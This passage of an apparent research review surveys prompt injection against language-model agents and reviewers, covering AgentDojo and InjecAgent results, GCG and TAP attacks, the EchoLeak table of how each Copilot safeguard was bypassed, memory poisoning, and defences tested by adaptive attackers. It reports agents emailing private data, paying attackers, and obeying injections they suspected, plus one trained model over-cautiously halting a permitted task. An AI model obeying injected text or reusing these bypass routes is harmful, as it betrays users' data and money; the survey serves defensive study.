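In a test with two questions, DeepSeek-V3 answered "Z" to a clean file that offered only A to D. Its answers to other clean files also matched parts of the instructions in the corresponding attacked files. Most likely, the researchers mixed up some files or text remained from an earlier conversation. Either mistake would make the comparison between clean and attacked files unreliable.

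### False statements in seized evidence

The writer of a text can also influence a model without giving it an instruction. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) studied models that help investigators examine seized computers in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*. A suspect controls most of the contents of the computer before the police take it, and the investigators have to read those contents closely.

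Breitinger and colleagues distinguish false statements, such as a false location stored in a photograph, from instructions. The same words can be either, depending on the reader. A person would treat "this file has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, while a model might take it as an order to leave the file out.

The distinction matters for defence because a detector like the one that caught AutoDAN's templates, which tests whether suspicious text distracts a model from a small task, does not flag a false location.

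In their first demonstration, the team put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, a copy of a computer's storage. They added a note, presented as an image classifier's output, that labeled the animals triceratopses and included an instruction to disregard the earlier label. The examiner asked Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, whether any pictures were classified as rhinos. It answered no and cited the note as its reason.

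The forensic software passed every file to the model as text, so the model could not process the photographs as images. When the team gave it access to the images, it flagged that the note contradicted them. This correction worked for only one of the two models the team tried.

The note contained both a false statement and an instruction, so the demonstration doesn't show which of them changed the answer. Two other notes were plainly instructions. One got the model to save to the examiner's computer a false warning about the evidence, and the other got it to contact an outside web address, which could alert the suspect. In the second case, the model considered that the note might be an attack but obeyed it anyway.

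Each demonstration was a single run on a small model. In wider tests, the attacks often failed because the model never opened the note, and larger models complied less often. The study shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't estimate how often they would succeed in a real investigation.

### False claims about earlier checks

A larger study of false statements found that they had almost no effect. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw. Comments in a program are notes for human readers and don't affect what it does. Eight models reviewed each program without comments and again with comments claiming, for example, that a security team had already approved the code.

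| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, false comments | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
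| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With the false comments, the models missed 48 flaws they had found before, but found 53 they had previously missed. Counting only the 48 would have made the attack look partly successful. With about 100 programs per model, though, the test could have failed to detect a real drop of a few percentage points.

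Thornton suggests that the models resisted manipulation because they could check the claims against the code. Reviewers of research papers have to make more subjective judgements, which may be easier to influence. But GPT-4o could have checked the sums on the test sheet and still gave the answers it was told to give. The instructions there were more direct, and GPT-4o is older than most of the models in Thornton's study, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much having a checkable answer matters.

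At least one of the code comments also told the model not to report the flaw, so the study is not a pure test of false statements either.

Thornton fixed the comments in advance, whereas Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, revised false comments in response to each detector's explanations. They changed more than 90% of the verdicts on four detectors built on GPT-4o, its smaller version or small open models. Adding more false claims doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports that excessive assurances of safety in short pieces of code made most of the less advanced models more likely to flag the code.

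### What a proper control requires

The basic control is to have the same model judge a copy of the text without the hidden instructions, in a new conversation and with the same request. Researchers should repeat this several times to measure how much the verdict varies on its own. They should also count changes in both directions, as Thornton did.

Any added text could affect a judgement, so a second control should contain harmless text of similar length in the same place. Thornton included neutral comments for this reason, and the five commercial models found between 91% and 95% of the flaws when these comments were present. Researchers would also need to test a false statement and an instruction separately to distinguish their effects.

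An attacker who gets many attempts needs a control with the same number of attempts. The method in *ALIBI* allows up to 60 comments for each program and counts a success if any of them changes the verdict. Suppose a detector would change its verdict on unaltered code 2% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one change in 60 would be

1 − 0.98<sup>60</sup> ≈ 70%

Repeated verdicts on the same code are not fully independent, so the true figure could be much lower. Researchers can measure it by submitting the clean program 60 times.

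## Prompt injection against agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as software that searches an inbox, sends an email or makes a bank transfer. An instruction hidden in a research paper can change what a reviewing model writes, and the same kind of instruction can make an agent send a private file to a stranger.

### The steps of an attack

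Suppose a user asks an agent who is coming to Tuesday's inspection of the Tarrow Dam. The agent opens the calendar entry, where a guest has added a sentence asking for the user's latest bank statement to be emailed to an outside address. The agent treats this as part of its task, finds the statement in the user's files and emails it. It then lists the guests, and the user sees only that correct answer.

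For an injection to work, the attacker has to put text where the agent will read it, such as in a calendar invitation, a product review or a web page, and the user has to give the agent a task that leads it there. The model must then treat the attacker's text as an instruction. The agent also needs suitable tools and permission to use them without asking the user, and it has to get details such as email addresses right.

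Willison (2025) lists three conditions for stealing data this way: the agent can read private data, it takes in text from an attacker, and it can send data out. An attacker who wants the agent to delete a file or buy something needs only the second condition and a tool that can take that action.

Making a chatbot say something takes fewer steps than making an agent act. An attack with five independent steps that each worked 80% of the time would succeed only 33% of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) notes that studies of automated jailbreaks often report success rates above 80%, while its own best attack on an agent reached 45%. The two figures come from different models and goals, so the comparison is rough.

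The study also has more direct evidence, from a language model used as a judge. The judge read an agent's first response and predicted whether the attack would succeed. When the agent ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, only 52.3% of the attacks predicted to succeed did so. The judge may have misread some responses, but in other cases the agent had apparently agreed to the attacker's request and then failed to complete it.

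*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) measured two of the steps separately and found that they are not independent in practice. It combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions would cause direct harm, for instance by unlocking the user's front door, and the other 32 would steal data. GPT-4, prompted to write out its reasoning before each tool call, carried out the attacker's instruction in 23.6% of cases. Adding a standard sentence about ignoring earlier instructions to the attacker's text raised this to 47.0%.

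In the data-theft attacks without that sentence, GPT-4 fetched the private data 32.7% of the time. When it did, it sent the data to the attacker in 97.7% of cases. The main difficulty for the attacker was getting the agent to accept the instruction at all. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools was much harder to attack, with attack success rates of 6.6% and 7.1%.

InjecAgent makes the attacker's job easier in some ways. It assumes that the right first tool call has already been made and gives the agent the attacker's text as the result, so the benchmark measures how the agent reacts to an injection but not whether it would reach one during a longer task. A language model generates the private data that the second tool returns, and the scores leave out responses that did not follow the required format.

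### How AgentDojo checks an attack

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test in which the agent has to do the whole task itself. It has four simulated environments, each with its own data and tools: a workplace with email, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Every user task in an environment is paired with every attacker goal there:

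(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 pairs

AgentDojo pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. In one pair, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day, and the attacker wants the agent to email a security code from the user's inbox to the attacker's address. AgentDojo puts the attacker's text in something the agent has to read to answer the user, so the attack doesn't depend on the agent happening to find it.

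After the agent finishes, a short program inspects the contents of the inbox, calendar, files and so on. It looks for an email sent to the attacker's address that contains the code. A separate program checks whether the agent answered the user correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

They first tested ten models with a message that seems to come from the user and asks the model to do the attacker's task before the original one. The table shows six of these models.

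| Model, 2024 | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

The more capable models were generally easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a weak model that accepts the attacker's task often fails to complete it, just as it fails at the user's. Command R+ is therefore a poor example of a secure model. But Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o and followed the attacker's instructions about a quarter as often, so an agent can be useful without being as easy to hijack as GPT-4o.

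The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. Three simpler versions, including a plain request to ignore earlier instructions, worked on GPT-4o only 4% to 6% of the time. Addressing GPT-4o by another model's name cut the success rate of the stronger message from 45.8% to 23.7%, while using the right names for both the model and the user raised it by only two percentage points. An attacker who isn't sure which model the victim uses is therefore better off leaving the name out.

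Attack success also depended on the task. Attacks in the Slack environment worked 92% of the time on GPT-4o, perhaps because the attacker's text made up a large share of what the tools returned. No attack got the agent to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two, which AgentDojo counts as a failed attack, although a real user would still have lost money or data.

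### Automated attacks in 2026

Researchers still use AgentDojo, although its first results are now mainly of historical interest. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four environments and reports that their behavior varied substantially. In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo to test whether software could find better injections than people had written. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each environment, for a total of 80 pairs. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, along with GPT-5.

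Hofer and colleagues compared two kinds of search. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) works much like the search for trigger words described earlier, and needs white-box access. It starts with a plain statement of the attacker's goal and puts 15 tokens before it and 15 after it. It then runs for 800 steps, replacing these tokens with others that make the agent more likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request. They aimed for agreement rather than the exact tool command because the command is long, and a single wrong character can break it.

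TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) needs only the target's responses. GPT-5 writes several possible injections, the target agent reads them, and GPT-5-mini scores each response from 1 to 10 for how willing the agent seems to follow the injection. The program keeps the most promising injections and GPT-5 revises them, for up to five rounds.

Each method had a single-task version and a universal version. In the single-task version, the attacker knew exactly what the user would ask. In the universal version, the attacker used 18 training pairs from three of the four environments to prepare one text that could be put around any goal. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal.

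| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | below 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | below 1% |
| TAP, single task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GCG could not run on GPT-5 because the model's internals are private, so the GCG figures for GPT-5 are for texts developed on the small models. There are no TAP results for Gemma3-4B because no available software supported that model's tool calls in the form the test required. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen did, but was worse at the users' ordinary tasks.

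The gradients were of little use. When Hofer and colleagues had GCG choose replacement tokens at random, it succeeded about 33% of the time in two of the environments, compared with about 25% when it followed the gradients. They conclude that an injection's meaning matters more than its exact tokens, and that a language model is better at working out that meaning.

TAP's lead also depends on how good that language model is. With GPT-5-mini writing the injections, universal TAP reached only 10.7% on Qwen3-4B, less than half of GCG's rate. The single-task version still did better than GCG, at 36.6%. Safety training also sometimes made the attacking model refuse to write an injection, or write one that included a warning to the target not to trust it.

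GPT-5 was far more robust than Qwen, and it did better under these tailored attacks than GPT-4o did against one fixed message in 2024. The two tests used different sets of pairs, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between 47.7% and 4.7%. GPT-5 often asked the user for more details before acting, which stops attacks that only work when no one is watching the agent.

However, an attacker can try more than once, and Universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs with GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to four attempts, but four attempts with an average success rate of 4.7% could not succeed on more than about 19% of the pairs. The 30% must also include repeated tests of the same text, since they tested each of the four versions six times. Up to 24 tries is a lot against one victim, but not for an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people.

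Qwen often obeyed text presented as an urgent order from an administrator. GPT-5 tended to ignore such orders and continue with the user's task, but it was more vulnerable to text that fitted the task. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained the attacker's account number and payment terms. GPT-5 remarked that the account number looked wrong and asked for confirmation, but it still worked from the false details. This attack is close to planted evidence, because the user did want the agent to follow the payment instructions in the bill.

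Texts that GCG developed on Qwen3-4B also worked on larger Qwen models, with success rates between 22% and 36%. They worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, at 7.7% for the universal version. These tests included only texts that had already succeeded on the original model, so texts not screened this way would probably succeed less often. For now, an attacker who wants to hijack a leading company's model seems to need to practise on that model or a similar one.

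### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Aim reported the problem to Microsoft and published it that June under the name EchoLeak.

The email contained instructions to take the most sensitive information Copilot could see and add it to a web address belonging to the attacker. A server records every address that a browser requests from it, so the attacker would receive the information as soon as the victim's browser tried to open the address. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim got past each of Microsoft's safeguards:

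| Safeguard or obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injections | The instructions seemed to be for the employee and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| The user has to click the link | Copilot's answer included an image, which browsers load automatically |
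| The browser loads images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf |
| Copilot names the sources it used | The email asked the reader not to mention it |

The attacker also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim made the email very long and divided it into sections on different workplace topics, so one section would probably match whatever the employee asked about. Anyone planting false evidence also has to get it retrieved.

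EchoLeak required less of the model than AgentDojo's attacks do. Copilot only had to write an answer containing a certain address, and the browser and the Teams service then sent the data without Copilot calling a tool. Willison's third condition, a way to send data out, can therefore hold even when an assistant has no email tool.

Reports call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the victim does have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume the employee at least occasionally asks it to summarise emails or find information. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports an account from Aim's co-founder in which Copilot scans emails in the background, which would make the attack even easier. Ravia's more detailed description supports Reddy and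 Gujral's version.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, which researchers reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed in July 2024. An email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and put it in a link, which the victim then had to click.

Microsoft took about five months to repair EchoLeak. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May, according to Goldman. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

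Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, and it did work on a real product, but it was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before it affected any customers, and Ravia reports the same. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked. Aim also had a commercial interest, since Ravia's report recommends the company's own guardrails as protection against this type of attack.

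### Flaws disclosed in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four teams that published successful attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks a button, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension in the browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

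Manifold rated this attack as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. Once the victim had installed a malicious extension, an ordinary software mistake gave the attacker control of Claude's tools. This was not a prompt injection, because the attacker didn't need to manipulate the model, but Constantin argues that all four attacks share one flaw.

Another team's attack used poisoned memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes how this can work, based on an August analysis by Forcepoint, another security company. The agent stores hidden text from a web page in its long-term memory as a fact, then retrieves it and relies on it weeks later during an unrelated task. The agent needs to visit the page only once, and the user may have forgotten the visit by the time something goes wrong.

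Browsers with built-in agents have a related weakness. A browser's same-origin policy normally stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent that works across all of a user's open sites can get around it. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests by University of Washington researchers in early 2026, in which text on one page could make the agents in four of seven browsers read data from other sites. Priyadarshini's *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (2026) reported the same count in July. The tests show that such an attack is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone had carried one out.

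### Attempts on public web pages

Attackers are also trying this outside the laboratory. The web scan mentioned earlier counted more than 12,000 injections, but it doesn't show how many agents read or followed them.

Zscaler, which sells security services, examined two campaigns more closely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings, then hid instructions where people would not see them. One site posed as documentation for a programming library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the official site.

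Zscaler then sent its own agent to the sites in a sandbox, an isolated test system, using 26 models. Four of them made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site to be genuine when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model made this mistake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. As with the altered bill, part of the deception was false information, which better evidence corrected.

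The campaigns were real attempts, but the four payments took place in Zscaler's own test, and Mascellino names no victims. Criminals still seem to expect to make money from the method. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that they were developing tools for it.

None of these reports identifies anyone who lost data or money because an injection hijacked their agent, but such losses could be hard to notice. In a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the data it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or their employer's records. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August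 2025, and there was no evidence of victims, but a company checking only its own computers might have missed an attack.

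## Filters and training against prompt injection, tested by attackers who adapt

EchoLeak's email got past a Microsoft classifier built to spot prompt injections. Other defences either filter out injected instructions or train the model to ignore them. Many stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests but did much worse against new attacks that researchers wrote to defeat them.

### Marking outside text

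The simplest defences change only the prompt. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, a family of methods that alter outside text so that a model can recognise it as data. They reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. In the version built into AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, software puts marks around every tool output, and the developer uses the prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions between the marks.

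Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool output, so the last thing the model reads is its real task.

A model can ignore either method, so the effect varies between models. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, tested both methods with AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. Spotlighting cut the attacks' success rate from 5.8% to 0.9% on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. On Google's Gemma 4 12B, the rate rose slightly, from 39.5% to 43.9%. They tested only the version of spotlighting that puts marks around the text, so other versions might have done better on Gemma.

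### Detectors

A detector checks outside text before the agent's model reads it. Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, is a small classifier that labels each tool output as safe or as an injection. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, software replaced every flagged output with a notice that data was omitted, which also removed any information the user needed. On Gemma, the detector cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also cut the share of attacked cases in which the agent finished the user's task from 64.0% to 42.9%.

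PIGuard is another classifier. Its developers tried to reduce "overdefence", where a detector flags harmless text because it contains words common in attacks.

DataSentinel, from 2025, works like the detector that caught AutoDAN's templates in the fact-checking experiments. It gives the text to a separate model that has been told to repeat a secret word, and flags the text if the model fails to do so. DataSentinel's developers went further and trained this model to be easy to hijack, so that it would also react to subtle instructions. They reported that it caught both known attacks and attacks adapted to it.

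### Training models to ignore injected instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy". The training examples contain conflicting instructions from different sources, and the correct response follows the source with more authority. They reported that the trained model also resisted kinds of attack not in those examples.

StruQ, also from 2024, puts the instruction and the data in separately marked parts of the prompt and trains the model to answer only the instruction, even when the data contains another one. SecAlign trains the model on two responses to each injected example, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injected instruction, to make the first more likely relative to the second. Its developers used two simple types of attack in training and reported that SecAlign also resisted stronger ones.

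This kind of training can make an agent too cautious, because tool outputs often contain instructions that it should follow. For example, a website may say that the user must enter a code sent to their inbox. When Dhouib and colleagues gave Gemma a task like this, changing a password, the ordinary model found the code and finished the job. A version trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to complete the task without help. The researchers suggest that training often penalises obeying tool outputs but rarely rewards acting on useful guidance from them.

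More training can make the side effects worse. Dhouib and colleagues trained Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from Nvidia, with SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign. Doubling the number of training steps cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on one programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

Their own method, RAISED, tries to preserve the model's normal behaviour. A frozen copy of the model first invents tasks with simulated tools, including many in which a tool output gives the agent a legitimate next step. It solves the tasks, and software checks the results. The frozen copy then writes injections for some of the tool outputs. A second copy trains on the same tasks, half of the time with the injections added, and learns to predict what the frozen copy predicted without them. For each token, the training reduces

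loss = sum over possible next tokens *w* of *q*(*w*) × log[*q*(*w*) ÷ *p*(*w*)]

where *q* is the frozen copy's probability on the clean text and *p* is the trained copy's probability. Suppose the frozen copy gives 90% to a token that continues the user's task and 10% to another. If an injection makes the trained copy give 50% to each, the loss is 0.37. The loss is zero when the two copies agree, so the model learns to act as if the injection were not there.

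The table shows the results for Gemma on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attacker's goal met | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| Spotlighting | 43.9% | 80.4% | 55.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 34.1% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

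SecAlign++ and RAISED both stopped almost all the attacks, but the agent completed more of the users' tasks with RAISED. Part of this advantage came from the training data. For this comparison, SecAlign++ was trained on about 5,000 examples without any tool use, while its developers had originally used about 51,000. When Dhouib and colleagues applied SecAlign++'s training method to Gemma using RAISED's tasks, the agent completed 82.2% of the users' tasks, close to RAISED's 83.5%.

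### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

All the attacks in that table were static, meaning they were written before the test and not revised for the defence. A defence can do well against such attacks by recognising their wording. An adaptive attacker changes the text in response to the particular model and defence.

A static test may also be a poor measure of a defence because the model already ignores the attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so even a useless filter would have appeared almost perfect.

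A fixed set also covers only some kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let *R*<sub>c</sub> be the share of scenarios in which a model resists the best attack of kind *c*. Then

lowest *R*<sub>c</sub> among the kinds tested ≥ lowest *R*<sub>c</sub> among all kinds

The two are equal only if the test includes the kind of attack the model resists least, and even an adaptive search can miss it. In one cited test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use text that imitates a new turn in the conversation.

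Training on too few kinds of attack can make a model weaker against others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests of the model. Early versions had learned to recognise injections in tool outputs but became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted. Anthropic also warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

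Developers who test their own defence adaptively may still not try hard enough to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences against adversarial examples, even though the developers of each had tried to test it adaptively.

Dhouib and colleagues tried to attack their trained models with PISmith, a program that learns to write injections by trial and error. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not count this in RAISED's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A search can fail because the defence is strong, the attacking program is weak, or the search stopped too early. They therefore claim only that RAISED resists static attacks.

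### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Each automated attack repeatedly proposed new texts, scored the target's responses and used the most promising texts to write more. One version followed the target model's gradients, another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and a third had a language model rewrite the best texts so far. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

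Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power that would take. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a group of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Some attacks used the target model's internals, while others needed only its outputs.

Adaptive attacks raised the success rate above 90% for most of the defences. AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the rewriting attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. People also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One successful attack on sandwiching presented the attacker's request as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much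 in this case, because the model treats the attacker's request as part of carrying out the user's.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, attacks in the same study also succeeded at least 95% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained with SecAlign++ to resist prompt injection, and against MELON. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if the outside text triggers the same tool calls.

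These rates show that most of the original near-zero scores were low mainly because the attacks used in testing were weak. They don't show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences and chose the attack they expected to work best on each. They also don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

### Attacks with a small budget

Ma and colleagues tested what an attacker could achieve with far fewer resources. Their program, AutoDojo, first tries existing injections on a defended agent. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then uses the results to guess the type of defence and write a new injection. It has six rounds for each attacker goal. The attacker doesn't know the defence or the user's exact request, and sees only how often each injection succeeds.

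The table gives results for three filters protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. DataFilter uses a language model to remove injected instructions from tool outputs, while the other two are classifiers.

| Filter | AgentDojo's standard attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

PIGuard went from stopping every attack to missing more than a quarter, but it still helped, since AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. The result also depended on the attacker and the model. The best of four earlier adaptive attacks, given the same budget, got past PIGuard 18.1% of the time. AutoDojo succeeded only 4.6% of the time when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

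PIGuard and ProtectAI also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. PIGuard's low attack rate therefore came partly from blocking too much, the problem its developers had set out to reduce.

The filters worked best when users gave precise instructions. Ma and colleagues sorted the requests into three groups. The first gave every detail, such as a new address to save. The second named the action but left details to a document, as in a request to pay the bill in a certain file. The third left the action itself to outside text, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded on 17.3% of the fully detailed requests but 54.2% of those that left the action open.

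An injection in a to-do list can look like any other item on it. A filter that searches for text resembling an instruction can't easily tell the injection from the genuine items, because those are also instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. Defences that limited which tools the agent could use, or where the details of an action could come from, did better on these requests.

### How small success rates add up

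Laboratories often publish the chance that one attempt succeeds, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack in a test by the security company Gray Swan worked 4.7% of the time on that model. If attempts were independent, the formula would give:

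| Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100. The assumption that attempts are independent fails partly because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt had a 9.4% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average success rate per attempt would still be 4.7%, but even after thousands of attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in only half of the scenarios. Repeating almost the same text also helps the attacker little, since a model that ignored it once will often ignore it again.

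Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, who can use each failure to improve the next attempt. In a Google DeepMind test described below, the attacker broke the strongest model in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. If the chance of success had stayed constant and equal across scenarios, the figure would have reached about 26% after 320 attempts, but it reached 34%. Learning from earlier attempts would produce such a gap, though chance may explain some of it because the test had only 100 scenarios.

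### Published rates for recent models

Anthropic's published success rates for prompt injection can differ greatly between settings for the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

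The measured success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding agent succeeded 7.03% of the time, and 2.09% with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of only 5.5% after 15 attempts against the same model in a more general Gray Swan test.

Opus 5 reduced the Gray Swan figure to 2.0%, and Anthropic's browser agent running on it resisted attacks in all 129 test scenarios. The browser result is strong, but it doesn't establish that the true rate of successful attacks is zero. If 2% of similar scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would contain none of them about 7% of the time (0.98<sup>129</sup>). An attacker who tried harder or used another method might also do better.

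Gray Swan's benchmark comes from a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports that every model failed at least some of the time. Laboratories now use the benchmark to test newer models, and Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on it to date. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition. Low scores on the benchmark therefore have the same weakness as low scores on other static tests.

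The choice of test has already led to disagreement. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, though it scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the company described the model's safety too favourably and that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

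### Adaptive attacks in November 2026

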